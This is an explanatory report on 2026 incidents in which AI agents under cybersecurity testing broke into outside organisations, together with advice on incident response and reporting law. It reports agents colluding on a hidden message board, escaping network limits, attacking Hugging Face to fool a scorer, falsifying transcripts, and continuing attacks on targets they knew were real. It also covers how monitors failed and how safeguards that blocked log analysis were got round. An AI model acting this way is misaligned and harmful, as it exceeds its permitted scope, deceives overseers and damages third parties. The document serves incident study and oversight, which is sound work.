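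## How OpenAI and Anthropic handled break-ins by their own models

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, while a configuration error at Anthropic had left its models with internet access. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three cases, and its search missed an older one.

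### The OpenAI timeline

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to attack software through one specified flaw. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The last column counts days from 11 July, when agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's servers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have | 46 before |
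| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had administrator control of the server that supplies software packages, and took it offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt server | 4 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | 0 to 2 after |
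| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | 5 after |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | 6 after |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package server, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack | 9 after |

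The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards, staff would have paused the runs at least an hour and a half before the agents reached the secrets.

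All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on weekends, and the last arrived at about 5 a.m. in San Francisco. OpenAI hasn't said that the timing mattered. But the people on call at such times are often junior, and they may hesitate to wake someone who could stop an expensive run.

Containing the model took even longer. OpenAI had shut down all known work with the internal model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running. A developer also needs an inventory of every copy of a model for containment, because it can't quarantine copies it has lost track of.

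### What each team knew

The team that noticed the message board in May knew the two most important facts, that agents meant to work separately were communicating and that some could reach the internet. OpenAI hasn't said which team this was or whom the team told. If its members were researchers, they may have seen the behaviour as cheating, which is a routine problem in training.

The responders on 27 June also knew about the message board and that agents were using the package server to move through the network. They apparently didn't discover that agents had gained administrator rights over that server the evening before. Their colleagues discovered it eight days later, only because the agents had overloaded the server and crashed it.

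By 5 July the evidence was much more serious, but the responders treated the case as a server break-in and closed the route they knew about. Rebuilding the server also happened to wipe the message board, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, so investigators could presumably still have read the messages, but the leaders of the response didn't know to look for them.

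This explains why restarting on 7 July seemed reasonable to someone who knew only that OpenAI had repaired the server. The agents that went on to attack Hugging Face came from a model trained while the message board and the internet access existed, and OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for tampering with their surroundings. Anyone who also knew what the May team had seen would have expected the agents to look for another way out, and they found one within a day of the restart.

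Nobody connected the facts, partly because each group had an explanation that satisfied it: models often cheat, a hacking test can be expected to scan a network, and most software has flaws. With a shared case record, later responders would have seen three problems on one server in six weeks, provided that the May team had opened a case and the responders had searched for the server's name before closing theirs.

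OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its on-call staff had correctly dismissed, so it is hard to judge the staff fairly. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Dempsey quotes this as "should have", which would be a clearer admission of fault. In August the company said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the warnings.

### The exchange that joined the two investigations

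Hugging Face's notice of 16 July described an autonomous system that had carried out thousands of actions and seemed to be built on a tool for security research. Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind it. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had found that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its servers. When OpenAI enquired the day after the notice, it asked about its own data and apparently didn't yet suspect its agents.

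OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face almost by accident. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to help cancel them. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised what had happened when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

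If Hugging Face already had that server name on 17 July, the companies could have made the connection three days earlier by exchanging technical details instead of a customer enquiry. OpenAI might then have stopped the tests before agents took over part of its cloud infrastructure on 19 July. A developer that runs hacking tests should check its test logs whenever someone reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent. Lawyers may worry that asking the victim for details looks like a confession, so the company should agree on the wording beforehand.

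OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, a day after making the connection. In its first account, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI didn't mention three earlier occasions when staff had seen signs of trouble. It did label the findings preliminary, and it published the earlier signals five weeks later.

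### How Hugging Face investigated

Hugging Face did better than OpenAI at noticing the attack, though as the victim it also had more reason to look. Its AI system for sorting security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, the last on the afternoon of 13 July, about 58 hours after the first leak of confidential data. Most of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page someone within minutes on any day, which suggests they didn't do so reliably before.

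Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's investigators first tried to analyze the attacker's logs with leading commercial AI models. The models' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on their own machines also kept stolen credentials inside the company.

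Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It doesn't argue for removing these safeguards. A smaller company may lack the hardware to run one, so developers should also approve trusted responders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for such users only after the attack.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

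OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that the internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some others gave up their own chances of passing the test so that the group could learn from their attempts.

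Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. An on-call responder could use both findings, because unsolvable tasks and very long runs are easy to identify before anything goes wrong.

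Hugging Face and OpenAI had concluded in July that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. The agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

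An agent's motive affects what investigators look for, because an agent that wants to fool a scorer has a reason to alter records, while one that only wants answers has little. METR found that agents had falsified small passages in about 7% of the transcripts it studied, apparently always as a trial. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI missed the cases METR found. Responders should keep at least one record of an agent's actions on a system the agent can't reach.

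METR agreed with OpenAI to limit its investigation to seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published and one that OpenAI requested. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the removals the report notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it took care not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

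METR also had to use AI for most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR says this model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. Like Hugging Face, METR had trouble with cybersecurity safeguards at first, until OpenAI switched them off for METR's investigation. Having a different developer's model read a sample would be a sensible check, although OpenAI might be reluctant to give a rival its transcripts.

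Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents. But METR says the instructions made clear that only the specified flaw was allowed, so the agents were not simply following a badly worded order.

METR's report is strong evidence about what the agents did. It can't show whether the staff handled the warnings well, because METR did not examine OpenAI's response, safeguards or planned repairs.

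### Whether better monitoring would have been enough

Judging by OpenAI's replay of the incident, its new monitoring would probably have paged staff more than a day before the breach. But on 27 June staff received an alert and let the run continue. The new monitor reads the agents' reasoning, so its alert would probably have been harder to dismiss than one about network scanning. The rule that staff must pause any run they can't clear may matter more than the earlier warning.

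When Anthropic later assessed its own incidents, it tested several monitors on the old transcripts. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. But some monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Monitors that read a model's reasoning should also assess its actions without that reasoning.

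### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday 23 July, two days after the disclosure. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, as soon as it saw transcripts in which Claude may have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April.

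All three incidents happened in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude's instructions incorrectly said that it had no internet access, and they didn't say which systems it could attack.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data. The model recognised that the company was real and carried on.
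- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real.

Anthropic was right to stop every test before confirming the details, and it did so faster than OpenAI had. It notified Irregular and the three victims on Monday 27 July. Calling them over the weekend would have been better, though three days were a small part of a delay of about three months. Anthropic reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

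The records needed to find the incidents had existed all along. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connection before the tests, watched the logs as they came in, or read more of the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's staff received no alerts, unlike OpenAI's staff, who misjudged several.

### The incident the first search missed

Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts because it needed to work quickly, but the search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

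Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, covering training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. It left unresolved a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess that incident later.

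The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it misses few others. A search that catches 80% of such incidents would have a 41% chance of finding all four (0.8 to the fourth power), assuming each detection is independent. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search. A better test would be to hide a few dozen realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. The first stage could also miss a model that misbehaved inside Anthropic's own network without using the internet.

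METR's investigation at OpenAI had a similar problem. On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents using the message board, and METR substantially revised its report. In both cases, an outside investigation led the company to more complete records.

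Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. It now describes the models' reasoning as biased towards continuing the task, and their behaviour as reckless. An early report can avoid this mistake by quoting what the model wrote and leaving the explanation open.

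METR has agreed to investigate these incidents too, initially for eight weeks. It can see transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are much broader than the ones it had at OpenAI.

### Representative Casar's questions

Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August to ask about the incidents. The company replied on 24 August, and on 2 September he called the reply insufficient. He complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs or fully answered most of his questions, including how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. He also wrote that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

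That criticism seems fair. The review followed another company's disclosure, and Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before then. His demand for all the logs is harder to meet, because publishing them could expose the victims' systems. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which lets outsiders check its account of the worst case.

Casar had also asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, and for the results of Anthropic's follow-up experiments. Anthropic's alignment assessment shows that there were other incidents and reports some of the results. His most useful question for judging the response was who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the test environments' network logs. If nobody was, better detection software would have made little difference.

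### Whether an agent is like an insider

Dempsey's suggestion that companies plan for AI agents as a kind of insider is useful for controlling access. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the package server. An employer whose staff shared one login couldn't easily tell who had used it or revoke one person's access. Each agent should have its own credentials, limited to its task and expiring when the task ends.

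Companies also cancel the keys of departing employees, and should do the same after each test. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because they had no further part in it.

Controls that rely on some colleagues refusing to join in wrongdoing, or reporting it, are less dependable when the colleagues are AI agents. METR looked at 533 agents that were already active on the message board when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Many recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so approval from a second copy adds little protection.

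A separate model assigned to review actions may do better. OpenAI's automatic reviewer checks another model's actions before they happen. OpenAI reports that in its own preliminary experiments on past runs, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

Watching a suspect for longer is also much riskier when the suspect is an agent. OpenAI got better evidence against its engineer by waiting nine days, but its agents went from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

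Interviews work much less well with models than with employees. Investigators can show a model its transcript and ask why it acted as it did, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers were inconsistent. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The reasoning a model wrote during the incident is better evidence, but Anthropic has already had to retract a conclusion based on such reasoning. Motive is also less useful for deciding what to do next. An employee who made an honest mistake may deserve another chance, but if a model attacks a company because it wrongly thinks the company is fictional, every copy of that model could make the same mistake.

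Investigators can return a model to an earlier moment and change the evidence, which they can't do with a person. When Anthropic did this with its transcripts, adding clues that an attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 go ahead much less often. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These experiments show what might prevent a repeat, which investigators often can't learn from an interview.

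Investigators need access to a model to question it or rerun its decisions, which can conflict with containment. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, so METR couldn't do either. Those precautions were sensible while OpenAI was still finding compromised systems. Once the emergency is over, a developer could let investigators run one copy on a machine with no connection to any other network.

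## Telling affected organisations, governments and the public

When Anthropic told two organisations in July 2026 that its models had broken into their systems, neither had noticed. The developer may be the only one that knows about such an attack, and the victim won't know to change its passwords or search its logs until someone tells it. But the developer rarely knows everything that happened when it notifies the victim, and it may also have to report to several authorities, each with its own deadline.

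### Who to tell first

The company should decide whom to tell first by what each recipient can still prevent. If someone is in physical danger, it calls the police or emergency services before anyone else. It then calls organisations that are still exposed. A hospital, for example, can cancel a stolen password within minutes of being told. The maker of any software the attacker exploited also needs an early call, because its other customers may have the same flaw. A lawyer can approve standard wording for these calls in advance, so that nobody has to wait while the legal department works out which laws apply.

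Regulators usually give companies between one day and two weeks to report an incident. If the same method would work on other developers' models, those developers need to hear soon. The public can often wait longest, since an announcement may warn a suspect or reveal a flaw before a patch exists. An exception is when the company can't identify the victims. For example, if a model has published a malicious software package that anybody could have installed, a public warning may be the only way to reach those who did.

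A criminal investigation can change the order in which the company notifies others. The police may ask the company to keep quiet, for example while they watch a suspected insider. The company should get that request in writing and ask whether it can still warn people who are at risk.

One person should keep a list of who has received which version of the facts, and when. Otherwise, a victim may learn from a newspaper what the company told a regulator two days earlier.

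### What to put in a first notice

Official forms differ in how much a company needs to know at the start. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template first requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause for the final report. The reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, includes detailed categories of cause from the outset, such as human error or intentional misuse. The Commission's approach suits a first notice better, because a company that has to name a cause on the first day will often guess. The paper's idea of marking each date as known, estimated or unknown is also useful.

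A first notice to a victim might read like this invented example:

> At 02:14 UTC on 3 March (known), an AI agent we were testing logged in to your billing server with an administrator's password. It stayed connected for about 40 minutes (estimated). We do not know whether it copied anything. We have stopped the agent and saved its records. Please cancel the password for the account "billing-admin" and keep all logs from 1 March onward. We will give your security team the agent's network addresses by phone. We will write again by 18:00 UTC tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

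The notice gives the recipient two things to do and a time for the next message. It leaves out why the agent logged in, because a victim doesn't need that explanation to cancel a password and an early explanation may be wrong. Anthropic had to withdraw part of its early explanation of its models' behaviour.

Companies often add that they have "no evidence" that anyone took data. This is reassuring if investigators have read every command the agent ran, but not if the relevant logs no longer exist. The company should therefore state in the notice what it has searched.

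Criminals send fake security warnings, so the recipient needs a way to confirm that the notice is real. The company should send it to the victim's published security address, leave out links, and include a reference number that the victim can check by calling the company's main switchboard. If a fact turns out to be wrong, the company should send a correction to everyone who received the original.

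### What the laws require

California's law is the model for New York's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, in the law's narrow sense, materialises and causes harm.
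- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition but sets a much shorter deadline.

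The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, serious harm to property or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for reporting. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act's reporting duty applies whether or not a developer has signed.

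| Law or code | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from deciding that one has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so; 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | In force from 1 January 2027 |
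| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025, with Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | As under the Act | Applies to developers that signed it |

The start dates for the two state laws come from the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

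New York's deadline is harder to postpone than California's. In New York, a company that knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred can't gain time by delaying its formal decision. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the law doesn't define discovery.

California's form is short. Developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description, and state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. They file it through a confidential portal that also accepts reports from the public, as described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Developers may amend a report as they learn more, so they have little reason to wait until the fifteenth day.

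Both states exempt these reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't use one to find out whether a particular developer reported a particular incident. The states will publish anonymised annual summaries, California's beginning in January 2027 and New York's a year later. Confidentiality should encourage fuller reports, but it makes it hard to tell whether companies comply.

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These are small sums for the biggest developers. Neither state's reporting rule requires a developer to notify an organisation its model has attacked, so any such duty must come from other laws, contracts or the developer's own policy.

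It is also uncertain how the state laws will fit with federal policy. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), New York's governor signed the original act a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Both states can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of their own, though New York would still want copies of the reports.

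An incident report under the EU code includes a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Developers update the report every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. They also have to check news stories, research papers and incident databases for incidents they have missed.

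### A worked example with copied weights

On Monday 7 December 2026 at 09:00, a developer's security staff find that someone has copied a frontier model's weights out of the network. They know of no injury. The developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, operates in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU code.

| Rule | Does it apply? | When the deadline falls |
|---|---|---|
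| SB 53, ordinary report | No, because the theft hasn't resulted in death or injury | Would be Tuesday 22 December |
| SB 53, urgent notice | Probably not, for the same reason | Would be Tuesday 8 December, 09:00 |
| RAISE Act | No, because it isn't in force yet and has the same injury condition | Would be Thursday 10 December, 09:00 |
| EU AI Act | Arguable, because the Act's definition depends on harm | Without undue delay |
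| EU code, first report | Yes, on the safer reading | Saturday 12 December |
| EU code, first update | Yes, if the case is still open | Saturday 9 January 2027, if the first report went in on 12 December |

The Saturday deadline comes from the code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which include copying weights out of a network. Such a theft probably has to be reported even if nobody has used the copy, because a deadline for stolen weights would otherwise make little sense. A developer could argue that an unused copy has not yet harmed anyone or anything, so there is no serious incident to report, but it would be taking a large risk to save little work.

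On a literal reading of California's law, the theft of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt. This is odd, because such a theft is close to the worst security failure a developer can suffer. Even the urgent reporting duty may not help, because it applies only to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death. If the thief used the weights in an attack that injured people, the developer would then have to report the theft. But the stolen copy sends no logs to the developer, so it might never learn that its weights were used.

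If the model instead copied its own weights by deceiving the people monitoring it, the incident could fall under the fourth definition even without an injury, in which case a report would be due by 22 December. SB 53's whistleblower rules use a second, broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of weights that causes damage to property. Employees who handle such thefts may therefore be protected if they raise concerns about one that the company doesn't have to report.

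If the thief also took personal data, EU data protection law would generally give the company 72 hours to notify a regulator, until Thursday at 09:00. If the company were listed on a US stock exchange and decided on Monday that the theft was material to investors, it would have four business days, until Friday, to disclose it. That is the only deadline here that requires a public announcement, and it doesn't apply to private companies.

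The developer should call the FBI, which can seek search warrants, on Monday morning. This is the most useful call, though none of the AI laws in the table clearly requires it. The developer should also warn any cloud provider whose systems the thief used, and consider telling Cal OES voluntarily.

### The Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a web portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A hearing followed in October.

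OpenAI took at least a month to notice what its agent had done, then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it noticed. A strict reporting law would have shortened only the second of these delays, and shortening the first would have required better monitoring.

OpenAI may have wanted to establish what the agent had reached before alarming a government about health records. That is a reasonable reason to wait a day or two. After that, the government needed to know that the agent might have reached the records, so that it could save its own logs and search them while OpenAI searched its transcripts. Anthropic, by comparison, notified the victims of its first three incidents three days after it had finished identifying them.

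Information Age reports that Asymmetric Security analysed the agents' activity in Australia and elsewhere using only public data. The agents had used disposable email accounts that expired after 48 hours, and some of the associated data was gone by the time anyone investigated, which made the case harder to settle. The analysts couldn't rule out access to sensitive data, but this doesn't mean that the agent read anyone's medical history. OpenAI's internal records may well answer the question better than public data can, which is a good reason for a developer to give victims its records of the attack along with its conclusions.

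The news caused an outcry in Australia, and some experts called for criminal charges. OpenAI apologised and set aside US$1 billion in AI credits to support the country's AI development. The credits don't help patients find out whether an agent saw their files, though they may help repair OpenAI's relationship with the country.

SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to notify Australia, because nobody appears to have been injured and a report under the law's ordinary rule would have gone to an office in California.

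### Notices to more than 100 organisations

OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, including Medicare, that its agents carried out unauthorised activity on their systems, according to Information Age. It found the activity by having AI systems search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

A notice of this kind means OpenAI found activity in its records that it thinks its agent had no permission to carry out. "Unauthorised activity" can cover anything from a few attempts to guess a web address to control of a server. The notice does not by itself show that the agent got in, that it took data or that the organisation's defences were poor. It also does not show that the organisation is now safe, since the agent may have left an account or a key behind.

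The absence of a notice is weak evidence that an organisation was unaffected. OpenAI may not have finished its search, and an agent that went through an outside service might have left little in OpenAI's records to identify the final target. An organisation with good reason to suspect an AI agent should ask the developer and supply the times and network addresses from its own logs. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI spent several days investigating the same attack separately before they compared details.

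A developer that notifies many organisations should label each notice with one of at least three categories: an agent got in, an agent tried and apparently failed, or the developer can't yet classify the case. Without these labels, a small charity might pay for a week of forensic work because an agent loaded one of its pages too often, while a hospital with a real intrusion might treat its notice as routine. The developer should also offer small organisations some technical help, since it caused the problem and many of them have no security staff.

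It is also unclear whether harm from one model across many people or places counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. A regulator might prefer one report that shows the common cause. But an incident that looks minor at each of 100 organisations may be serious in total, so the report should list all the victims.

### Sharing with other developers

The main voluntary channel for warning other developers is the March 2025 agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's six members. The Forum's brief sets out what members can share and how recipients may use it.

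The agreement covers jailbreaks and other weaknesses in models, details of likely attackers, technical signs that someone is trying to get into or manipulate a model, and findings about dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to act autonomously.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's terms, recipients may use shared information only for listed purposes related to safety and security, such as improving detection, testing models or preparing for incidents, so a company may not use a rival's weakness in a sales pitch. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and to comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

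An abuse team that finds a new attack on its safeguards would share a description of the method, with its customers' personal details removed, and list the network addresses or phrases that another company could search for. It should also say how confident it is in its findings, so that other companies don't repeat a mistaken ban.

The categories don't cover everything an abuse team handles. A fraud ring that uses a model to write convincing emails, without a jailbreak or a stolen key, doesn't clearly fit any of them, so companies would have to share that case through a separate arrangement. The agreement also leaves out non-member developers, including xAI and the Chinese companies, though the Forum says it wants to add other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments.

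The Frontier Model Forum reports that sharing in the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at its members. It gives no count of reports or examples of attacks stopped, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the sharing made. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the material consists of working attacks, but the Forum could publish how many warnings it passed on and how quickly members acted on them.

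### Whether to tell the government within 24 hours

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed that US law require frontier developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Ortega works at Apollo Research, one of the outside organisations that now assess OpenAI's models.

Under the proposal, a developer writes a "national security case", a safety case covering threats to national security, before releasing a model. It might claim that the model can't meaningfully help an amateur attack a power grid. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident. If the developer finds someone using its model to plan an attack on a substation, the claim looks false and the 24 hours begin, even if no power is lost.

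The first notice to the agency would briefly describe what has happened so far, the effects and the developer's response. The developer and the agency would each have named contacts, and the agency would answer urgent calls at any hour. The agency would coordinate containment if necessary. Afterwards it could investigate the cause, with access to the model, and order all relevant developers to improve their defences.

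Ortega supports this with rules from other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. Laboratories that receive federal funds for genetic engineering must report within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment. Airlines must report accidents immediately. These industries also report near-misses. In 2024 a nuclear operator notified its regulator because a secondary containment building had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of an imminent meltdown.

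This definition would cover some events that SB 53 does not. Stolen weights could count before anyone was hurt, if the national security case had claimed the weights were secure. But developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review the documents before release. The proposal covers only publicly deployed models, although it could in principle extend to internal ones. As written, it would not have covered most of the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

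The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must state the cause and the damage before they have had time to establish them. Ortega's form avoids most of this problem because it doesn't include the cause. A quick report can still mislead by being incomplete. If OpenAI had notified the government on 6 July, a day after finding that agents controlled one of its servers, the notice would probably have described a server break-in that staff had contained. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board, so they couldn't have reported it. The agency might have asked why OpenAI was restarting its tests the next day, but only if someone there understood the risk.

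Early reports can also contain dangerous information. That July notice might have described a flaw in Artifactory that JFrog had not yet patched, and a government inbox full of such reports would be an obvious target for foreign hackers. The first notice should name the affected product and leave the technical details for a secure conversation. In an insider case, it can also leave the suspect's name for later.

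Short deadlines can also produce too many reports. An agency that was told of every jailbreak within a day would soon have more reports than it could handle, like an on-call engineer with too many alerts. But a short deadline adds little work if it applies to few events, and a late report can allow much more damage when the harm is spreading. Ortega's aviation example is an extreme case of the benefit of speed. On 11 September 2001, US authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center.

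A sensible law would require developers to give notice within 24 hours in three cases: someone has copied a frontier model's weights, a model has entered another organisation's systems without permission, or an attack that uses a model threatens lives or essential services. The notice would contain only what the developer knows by then, and a fuller report would follow within two or three weeks. Developers could report near-misses in a monthly summary, with no penalty for including an event that turns out to be harmless.

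Developers could do most of this without a new law. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it already has a 24-hour communication protocol and government contacts for specific kinds of risk. The institute's assessment, which lists company publications up to October 2025, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. New York will require large developers to name three contacts for official inquiries. Companies also need a list of officials they can reach at any hour, and the person on call should have permission to phone them without first contacting an executive.

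## Judging whether the teams work

Anyone judging a developer's response teams should ask for records of what the teams have done, because a developer can keep up-to-date contacts at every agency and still take weeks to notice an incident. An auditor should ask for the complete files on the last few serious incidents, with original timestamps, and for twenty dismissed alerts that the auditor picks at random. A board member should ask about every case where a manager overruled someone who wanted to pause a run, ban a customer or call the police. A regulator should ask which incidents the company decided it didn't have to report, and why.

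### Six measures and how they mislead

A company can improve any of these figures without improving its response, so the last column lists what to request with each one.

| Measure | How to count it | What to request with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognition | From the earliest signal in the company's records to the moment someone correctly identified the incident | Every signal that investigators found afterwards |
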